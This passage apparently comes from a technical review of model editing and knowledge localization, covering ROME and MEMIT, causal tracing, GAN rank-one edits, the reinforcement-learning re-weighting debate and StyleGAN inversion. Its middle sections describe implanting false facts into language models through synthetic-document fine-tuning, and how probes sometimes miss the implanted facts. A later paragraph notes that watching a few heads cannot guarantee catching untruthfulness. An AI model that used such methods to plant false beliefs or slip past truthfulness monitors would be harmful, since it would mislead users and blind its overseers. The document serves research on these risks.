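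Liu and colleagues describe this as a complete collapse on all four of their data sets, but their figures are more mixed. On one set, Wiki-Counterfact, the new answer followed the negated prompt in only 4% to 8% of cases, while the ordinary prompt still produced it in 65% to 78%. Unedited language models can also handle "not" badly, so a fair comparison needs to include how often an unedited model continues "is not" with "French".

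In their second test, which doesn't depend on negation, they asked the edited model whether the new statement was true or false. With Qwen2.5-7B, a MEMIT edit produced the new answer in 93.4% of cases on the extended CounterFact, but the model judged the statement true in only 37.3%. This can happen because the formula used to search for the value doesn't reward the word "true". The two scores would probably be closer if the edit had changed a fact that the model uses in different ways.

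These results show that linking the tower to Rome is a weaker new combination than putting a hat on a horse. The hat is visible and fits horses in many poses, but the link to Rome often fails when the answer has to take another form.

### Teaching a fact with thousands of documents

A fact in ordinary training data appears in many contexts, with its reasons and consequences. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to reproduce this for false facts. For each one, they wrote a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the fact is true, and had a language model turn the description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained an adapter for Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture.

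They compared this method, synthetic document fine-tuning, with AlphaEdit and with prompts designed to be as convincing as possible. They implanted 24 false facts one at a time, ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F.

Belief depth measures how deeply a model holds a fact written into it, using three criteria. The fact should affect related tasks, survive challenges, and produce internal signals that resemble those for true statements. These criteria describe behaviour and measurements, so they can be applied without settling whether a language model believes anything.

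For related tasks, Slocum and colleagues asked the models to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, or estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Both the prompts and the documents made models use the false temperature in these tasks. AlphaEdit did poorly, often implanting one part or consequence of a fact without the rest.

When challenged, models trained on documents mostly kept the new fact, while models given it only in a prompt often gave it up. The researchers told each model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Having a trained Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens made little difference. In one case it mentioned that 350 °F is the common advice and still settled on 450 °F.

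The most implausible facts were fragile. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text.

For the third criterion, Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal signals. Ordinary probes classified most implanted facts as true. The researchers then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained new probes specifically to find the false ones. The new probes found most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about recent events before that point. A successful probe may have detected something other than falsehood, since the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did.

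The adapter and AlphaEdit differ in the data they received as well as in where they change the weights. The adapter learned from 40,000 documents, while AlphaEdit received the description as a list of one-sentence edits, because a single edit of this kind can't express a fact with many parts. The variety of the documents also matters, since Slocum and colleagues found that fine-tuning on paraphrases of the description generalised less well. The documents mention many of the fact's consequences, so the model may repeat some answers from them instead of inferring them from the fact. This is less likely for estimates only distantly related to the fact, such as how gravity would affect the chance of finding planets around other stars.

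A language model wrote all the documents on request, so anyone with a suitable prompt could get texts about a world of hotter ovens. Training made the fact the model's default and made the model somewhat resistant to arguments against it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) examines whether a prompt can do this too. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents with the relevant facts listed in a tagged part of the prompt, so that the models would learn to accept whatever the tag contained. This worked better than prompting the original model, but under repeated objections these models gave up the fact more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about it.

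### Names the model has never met

So far, every new fact has connected things that the model could already write about. Suppose instead that somebody edits a model to place an invented company, "Brelvane Industries", in Lisbon. ROME can compute a key from the pieces of the name and attach Lisbon to it. The model could then infer the country and the language, because those follow from Lisbon, but it could only guess what the company makes.

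Fine-tuning can add new facts to a model, but slowly. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) trained a model on questions, half of which it could already answer. It learned the answers to the other half substantially more slowly. As it learned them, it also became more likely to give false answers about things it had previously gotten right, in proportion to the number of new answers it had learned.

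Gekhman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge from its original training. In the terms used for images, re-weighting is easy, while adding new content is slow and has side effects. The model did eventually learn the unknown answers, so adding new content is difficult but possible. An unknown answer may also be just a missing link between two names the model already knows, like the tower and Rome.

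*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible cause from other research. After a model learns new facts, the names in the answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. The edited models similarly favoured the word "English", but here the effect came from ordinary training.

To study unfamiliar things, researchers must check that their inventions are absent from the training text. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) checks this for Pythia, a family of language models trained only on a public collection called The Pile. For each type of fact, the researchers sampled 1,000 real and invented names and counted how often each occurred in the collection. The median count was between 112 and 1,989 for real names, depending on the type, and between 0 and 2 for invented ones. Searching all the text is a much stronger check than searching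 a sample. Some invented names did occur in the collection, so inventing a name doesn't guarantee that nobody has used it before.

Fictional names are a poor substitute for newly invented claims. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates these claims from fictional cities and words in languages such as Dothraki and Na'vi, which probably appear in models' training data. A model may therefore be thoroughly familiar with a claim about a Dothraki word, even if the claim is false of the real world.

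*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) builds an invented world from a network of facts in the database Wikidata. A language model replaced the real names with fictional ones, starting with countries and working outwards. The result has about 25,000 entities and 54,500 links between them. Only the names are new; the 39 types of relation, which a model needs to reason from one fact to another, come from the real network.

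An invented entity can therefore be a new component, even though most of what makes it useful is already in the model. *SPA* (2026) uses the same approach as the synthetic documents to teach a model the content of a small, specialised collection of texts. It expands the collection into a much larger one, then trains the model on it in the same way the model was originally trained. The unfamiliar names then appear in many sentences whose other words the model already handles well.

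A direct comparison with ROME could use names that a search has shown to be absent from The Pile. Researchers could teach Pythia the same facts about these names with a rank-one edit and, separately, with synthetic documents, then ask each version the ripple questions. If the edited model could answer questions that depended on several facts about an invented company, and not just on the city where the edit had put it, the edit would have added more than an association between the company's name and that city.

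### The same dispute over reinforcement learning

A rank-one edit is designed to change one fact, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes the weights in whatever way makes correct answers more frequent. Researchers disagree on whether this kind of reinforcement learning adds new abilities or makes solutions the model already generates more common.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning re-weights what a model already generates. They measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ tries is correct. Trained models do better with one try, but with many tries the original models catch up and solve some problems that the trained ones miss. They conclude that the original models already contained all the trained models' reasoning paths. The comparison by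 Wu and colleagues showed the same pattern.

One possible reason is that the model earns no reward on problems it never solves during training, so there is nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this argument but claims that a curriculum can take a model beyond its original limit. Its test is whether the trained model can solve problems that the original model failed to solve in the same large number of tries.

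Yuan, Chen and colleagues defend the other view in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a paper presented in 2026. They argue that a model learns new skills in reinforcement learning by combining old ones, which would be new combinations in the terms used here. As the title suggests, a model that can compute two functions separately learns to feed the result of one into the other.

Several experiments support at least part of this. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used the Countdown puzzle, in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations and found that trained models could solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training, and puzzles whose solutions had new tree shapes. Trees with most of the calculations on the right-hand branch remained difficult.

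*Composition-RL* (2026) trains models on pairs of problems joined so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, which were not in the training data, a model with four billion weights scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For the largest model, with 30 billion weights, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. These gains could still be re-weighting, because a model that already solves 40% of the chains doesn't need a new ability to solve 69%.

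In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored over 69% on each but almost always failed problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that called for a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, though training on the combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

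*Select and Improve* (2026) comes closest to contradicting Yuan and colleagues. The researchers first fine-tuned models on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. When the worked examples included some chains of two, the models improved substantially on the longer chains. When they included only single problems, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the models had the separate skills. The researchers describe this as in tension with the earlier claim, but the two settings differ, so both results may hold.

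Repeated sampling has trouble settling the dispute. For example, if a solution has eight steps and the original model takes each step correctly 10% of the time, it completes the solution once in 100 million tries, which no pass@k test would detect. If training raises each step to 90%, the success rate becomes 43%. Yue and colleagues could call this re-weighting, because every step was already possible, while Yuan and colleagues could call it a new skill, because nobody would have seen the original model produce the whole solution.

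The same example suggests why *Select and Improve* needed to start with short chains. At 10% per step, a chain of two succeeds once in 100 tries, often enough for training to reward it, while the chain of eight almost never succeeds. Once training on short chains has made each step more reliable, longer chains succeed often enough for the model to learn from them.

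## What the edits show about where knowledge sits

Changing one layer can make a language model write about an Eiffel Tower in Rome, but this doesn't prove that the layer stored the tower's location. Researchers often change part of a network, see the expected change in the output, and infer that the part stores the knowledge in question. The part they changed might only affect how the model uses knowledge stored elsewhere. The same edit might also have worked in another layer, or it might have added a rule to a layer that previously held nothing on the subject.

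### How to pick a layer

Part of the case for the inference comes from Progressive GANs, where the units that match objects cluster in layers 4 to 7. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Bau and colleagues pointed out in 2018, the latent code and every layer contain the information that a tree will appear. The form of that information differs between layers. In the first layer, only two units matched anything, and both responded to the ceiling of the room, while in the middle layers single units matched trees or sofas. The clustering therefore shows where a simple edit can target an object.

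To put hats on horses, Bau and colleagues needed a layer that works like a table of keys and values, in which the features at one location decide what appears there. To test for this, they rendered small patches of features with everything around them set to zero. They then used FID to compare these patches with random crops of ordinary generated images, where a low value meant that a patch depended little on its neighbours. Layers 6 to 11 of StyleGAN v2 and all layers from the fourth onward in the Progressive GAN scored best. The church edits changed the seventh convolutional layer and the smile edit changed the ninth, and both layers produce feature maps within the StyleGAN range.

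This test shows whether the editing method suits a layer, not where the generator keeps its knowledge of trees. Even the late layers of the Progressive GAN pass this test, although their units match only materials, edges and colours. The FID also compares two collections of patches, so it can't confirm that an individual patch shows the same object on its own as it did in its scene. Bau and colleagues say it usually does, and they show examples.

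The search for the edit that made windows darken the table comes closer to comparing layers. The error was lowest at layer 6, but the researchers don't report the errors at the other layers, so layer 6 may have been the only one that worked, or it may have had only slightly lower error than layer 5.

Where people have compared layers, the best one to edit depended on the task. For the stretched cats, the second layer worked best for the outline of a face and the ninth for ears. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, rank-one edits corrected more of an image classifier's mistakes at deeper layers. This is probably because the deeper layers have merged many small patches of texture into one representation of a snowy road, which a single key can match. The success of these edits doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier stores its knowledge of snowy roads near its output.

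### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

ROME's default layer came from a method called causal tracing. The tester first runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and records the model's internal vectors. On a second run, the tester adds random noise to the tokens of the name, so that the model no longer recognises it. In a third run, again with noise, the tester puts one of the recorded vectors back and sees how much of the right answer returns. As a fraction of the possible recovery, the effect is

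$$\frac{P(\text{restored}) - P(\text{noised})}{P(\text{original}) - P(\text{noised})},$$

where each $P$ is the probability of the correct answer. For the Space Needle, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring a vector brought it back to 0.5, the effect would be 0.54. In practice, testers restore several neighbouring layers together, because a single one often does little.

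Averaged over many facts, MLP effects are largest in the early to middle layers, which led Meng and colleagues to edit layer 6 of GPT-J. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether tracing a particular fact predicts where to edit it. For many of the 652 facts they took that GPT-J completed correctly, the tracing effect peaked well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

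They then used ROME to write a false answer for each fact at nine layers, from the first to the twenty-eighth and last. They scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise, so going from 0.01 to 0.80 scores 0.79/0.99, or about 0.8. If the edit replaces a stored fact, it should succeed most where tracing finds the fact. At layer 6, the correlation between edit success and the tracing results was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, the tracing results alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

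ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left very little variation for tracing to explain. The 94.7% probably reflects mostly the gap between the last layer and the rest. The last layer scores lower because ROME changes the model's response at the last token of the name, but the model predicts the city at the last token of the prompt, and there is no attention after the final layer to carry the change from one to the other.

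The other experiments by Hase and colleagues are harder to explain away like this. They added MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning with a cap on the weight changes, and they tried four other goals besides inserting a false answer:

- restoring the answer that the model gives when the name is noisy
- making the true answer less likely
- making the true answer more likely
- making the model give the true answer even when the name is noisy.

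Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2%. Tracing hardly helped even with erasing facts, where one would expect a map of stored facts to be most useful. The link was clearest when the model was fine-tuned to produce the true answer from a noisy name, which is almost the same task as the tracing itself. Results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and for a different kind of tracing that sets internal signals to zero.

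Why does an edit work at a layer where tracing finds nothing? Hase and colleagues suggest that one layer can override what others contribute. The structure of a transformer makes this plausible. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, so after $L$ layers the vector for a token is

$$r_L = r_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l,$$

where $r_0$ is the starting vector and $m_l$ is what layer $l$ adds. If the layers in between didn't react, adding a vector that means "Rome" at layer 5 would give the same total as adding it at layer 15. They do react, and Hase and colleagues find the success of such edits puzzling, since swapping the layers of a transformer badly damages it. Part of the answer may be that ROME searches for a suitable value afresh at whichever layer it edits, using the model's final output as a guide. The search can then compensate for much of what the later layers do.

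Hase and colleagues still see some use in causal tracing, since it drew attention to the last token of the name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. In their view, tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the network, which need not be where editing can change the answer. Their experiments used short English prompts and models of up to six billion weights, so larger models or other kinds of knowledge could behave differently.

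### Random heads that work as well as chosen ones

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, challenged the inference that knowledge sits where an edit succeeds. They looked for a case in which an edit at a chosen place works as well as possible, then repeated the edit at random places.

They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a 32-layer language model. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which copy different information between tokens, for a total of 1,024 heads. An earlier method, Inference-Time Intervention, trains a simple classifier on each head's output to tell truthful answers from false ones, picks the 16 heads where this works best, and adds a fixed vector to their outputs. The test questions come from TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness,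 because a model that declines every question gives no false answers.

Wang and Veitch found that editing the chosen heads worked much better than editing 16 random sets of 16 heads in the same way ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). This may not mean the chosen heads are special, because the method uses the same measurements to choose the heads and to compute the vectors it adds. Where the classifier works badly, the vector is probably poor too, so a random head may have failed only because it received a bad edit.

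They therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. If $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer and $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ adds to the running vector, the edited layer gives

$$r' = r + (a^T o)\sum_{h \in H} W_h\, b_h,$$

where $r$ is the layer's usual result, $H$ is the set of selected heads, and training adjusts the vectors $a$ and $b_h$. This is a rank-one weight change. Its purpose was to make truthful answers more probable relative to false ones.

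With these edits, training only the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training every head, and the random heads were often just as good. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 single heads picked at random. For five of them, training that head alone worked as well as training every head, though none of the five had stood out in the original measurements. If the sample was typical, between about 70 and 430 of the model's heads would each work that well.

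The experiment does not fully isolate single heads. The set $H$ limits the heads through which the edit acts, but the factor $a^T o$, which sets its strength, depends on all 32 heads in the layer. The other heads could therefore influence when an edit to one unremarkable head takes effect. Wang and Veitch mention replacing this factor with a constant, but they kept it to come closer to the best possible edit. Repeating the single-head edits with a constant would show how much of their success comes from the rest of the layer.

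The chosen heads also kept a slight advantage when the model rated fixed answers instead of writing its own. They may be involved in how the model evaluates statements, though Wang and Veitch warn that this result isn't rigorous evidence either.

How much the result matters depends on what "localized" means. A successful edit always shows that the behaviour can be changed from that place. But someone who wants to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching 16 heads also needs to know that the model can't become untruthful without a detectable change in those heads. One counterexample is enough to prove that a successful edit doesn't guarantee this. ROME's high scores at nearly every layer suggest that single facts can also be changed from many places, so truthfulness may not be unusual in this respect.

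### Names and brushwork in text-to-image models

Concept erasure in image models also shows that editing one part of a model can control what it generates even when the knowledge is stored elsewhere. Inputs other than ordinary prompts often brought erased concepts back, so the ability to draw them had survived outside the edited matrices. UCE's success on ordinary prompts therefore does not show that the matrices it edits held the model's knowledge of French horns, as the usual inference would suggest. Shi and colleagues' recovery of bicycles locates the surviving ability only roughly, somewhere between the signals they altered and the finished image.

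Painting styles are also hard to locate in one part of a model. Changes to the denoising network were enough to give the photograph-only model Van Gogh's style, but its unchanged decoder must already have been able to render the brushstrokes.

### The limit set by the later layers

Although a successful edit is poor evidence about the layer it changes, it is good evidence about the layers after it. Let $h$ be the layers before the edited one, $g$ the edited layer with weights $W$, and $f$ the layers after it. The generator is then

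$$G_W(z) = f\big(g(h(z);\,W)\big).$$

The later layers set the same limit as for the unedited generator, whatever weights we choose:

$$\mathrm{range}(G_W) \subseteq \mathrm{range}(f).$$

No edit to this one layer can produce an image that $f$ can't draw from any feature map. Conversely, once the edited generator has drawn a horse in a hat, we know that $f$ could draw one before the edit. (StyleGAN also sends the latent code to its later layers, so there $f$ means those layers together with the codes they normally receive.)

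The range of $f$ may be much larger than the set of images the generator normally produces. In the fourth layer of a Progressive GAN, the feature map has 8 × 8 locations with 512 channels each, or 32,768 numbers, while the latent code has only 512. Ordinary sampling therefore reaches at most a 512-dimensional surface within a 32,768-dimensional space. Most of the remaining feature maps presumably give nothing recognisable, but a great many could still give pictures that no latent code produces.

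The limit also depends on which layer we edit. Suppose we edit one layer later. The old $f$ was that layer followed by the rest, so the rest can produce any image the old $f$ could, given the right feature map. Moving the edit towards the output therefore either loosens the limit or leaves it unchanged. At the last layer, which turns features into colours, almost any image should be possible.

The limit is looser in late layers, but the keys there describe edges and colours, so an edit can't easily pick out horses' heads. In the earliest layers, the limit is tightest and single locations don't yet correspond to objects. The middle layers would therefore be the best place to edit objects even if they stored no more knowledge of objects than the other layers.

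A rank-one edit is much more restricted. In the linear case, it adds the same pattern $\Lambda$ at every location and varies only the strength. The pattern can't contain a separate hat for each pose of the edited horses, so the later layers must combine it with the head's other features to draw a hat that suits the horse. Success across these poses is better evidence that those layers encode how to draw hats than a single successful picture would be.

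Failures are harder to interpret. An attempt to put star-shaped stickers on cats produced blurry stars. The layers after the edit may have been unable to draw a sharp star, or some feature map would have produced one but the weight change couldn't create that map on cats in general. Holding all the weights fixed and searching for the feature map directly could show which explanation is right. Bau and colleagues used this kind of search in 2019 when they tried to reproduce photographs of fences.

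### Cats and cars from a face generator

*Image2StyleGAN* showed how much a generator can draw with its weights fixed. Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) took a StyleGAN trained only on human faces and searched for codes that would reproduce given pictures. They used the extended space $W^+$, as Wang and colleagues later did for the warped cat. This space has a separate input for each of the 18 layers, so the search could adjust 9,216 numbers instead of 512. Each picture took 5,000 steps, or just under seven minutes.

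They tried 25 pictures, five from each of five classes. The table shows the average error remaining after the search (in units of 100,000) and the average distance of the codes from the average face. For each class, it gives the result from the better of two starting points. The last row shows a separate test on a single face.

| Picture | Remaining error | Distance from the average code |
|---|---|---|
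| Human face | 0.31 | 30.7 |
| Cat | 0.74 | 71.0 |
| Dog | 0.85 | 75.1 |
| Car | 1.27 | 82.6 |
| Painting | 3.45 | 105.3 |
| Face shifted 140 pixels to the right | 0.78 | 48.6 |

The reproductions of cats, dogs and cars were only slightly worse than those of faces, and even the paintings were recognisable. However, using one ordinary code for all the layers didn't give reasonable results. The shifted face had a slightly larger error than the average cat picture. For a generator trained on aligned photographs, the position of a face can evidently matter as much as whether the picture shows a face.

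Training on faces had given the network something useful for drawing cats. When Abdal and colleagues ran the same search on a network with random weights, the results were much poorer. They ran this comparison to check whether the search was simply storing the picture in the code. The code has 9,216 adjustable numbers, which take up about 37 kilobytes at the usual four bytes each, enough for a small compressed photograph.

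The model seems to have reproduced pictures of cats without drawing on knowledge of cats. When Abdal and colleagues blended the codes of two pictures that weren't faces, the outlines of human faces appeared in between. They conjecture that the early layers still lay out something like a face, and that the later layers paint over it until it is unrecognisable. In another test, they kept one picture's codes for the first nine layer inputs and took the last nine from a picture in a different style. This transferred colours and textures well, but pictures that weren't faces lost much of their structure. They conclude that only the codes for faces are meaningful, in that blending and modifying them still gives sensible pictures.

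Two further results fit this reading. When Abdal and colleagues removed the nose from a photograph, the search reproduced a face without a nose, so the extended codes don't force the generator to complete a face. When they repeated the experiment with generators trained on cats, cars and bedrooms, the reproductions were clearly worse than with the face generator, even for pictures of the kind a generator was trained on. They attribute this to the lower quality of those training photographs, but whatever the reason, a generator's ability to reproduce a cat depends surprisingly little on whether it was trained on cats.

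The search itself is imperfect. When the researchers fed a reproduction back in as the new target, seven times in a row, each round lost a little detail, although a code for the target certainly existed. A poor match can therefore understate what the generator can produce. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* describes a follow-up, Image2StyleGAN++, which recovers fine detail by also adjusting the random noise that StyleGAN adds at each layer.

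These results don't prove that an edit to one layer could make the face generator draw cats. The search gave every layer an unusual code. If only one layer were edited, the later layers would still receive their ordinary codes, and the range of images they could produce could be much smaller. The search also found a separate code for each picture, whereas an edit has to work with one set of weights for all the latent codes. A fairer test would fix the later codes at ordinary values and search for a feature map in a middle layer that produces a cat. If that succeeded for many cats, a single-layer edit might be able to produce them too.

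### One picture, several kinds of knowledge

To draw a door on a church, a generator must represent what doors look like and where they belong, and turn this into pixels. The experiments suggest that these abilities are spread over different layers. In the Progressive GAN, the later layers draw materials and edges, but they also affect where doors appear. Given the same door signal, they produced a door on a wall but not in the sky, so they must contain some of the knowledge of where doors belong.

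The face generator shows how separate these abilities can be. Its later layers can draw fur and car paint, while its early layers still seem to arrange everything like a face. In the language model, the layer that ROME changes links the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and the unchanged layers turn that link into sentences about the Vatican. Knowledge about the Eiffel Tower therefore involves several abilities, which depend on different layers.

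Some knowledge may not be stored anywhere. A horse generator that never draws hats on horses need not contain a rule against them. Its early layers may never produce the feature map that would lead to a hat. If so, an edit that makes it draw hats adds a new rule, and the rule's location reflects where the researchers chose to put it.

When a model gives a true fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, something in the model must make "Paris" the answer, so it makes sense to look for it. Overwriting the answer doesn't show where the original came from, because a strong enough signal from another layer can drown it out. It would be more informative to disable one layer's response to the tower and check whether the model can still connect it with Paris in other wordings, in the reverse direction and in questions about nearby sights. If it can't, and similar damage to other layers doesn't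 have this effect, that layer is at least necessary for the fact. If the model can still make the connection whichever layer is disabled, several layers probably hold enough of the fact to compensate.
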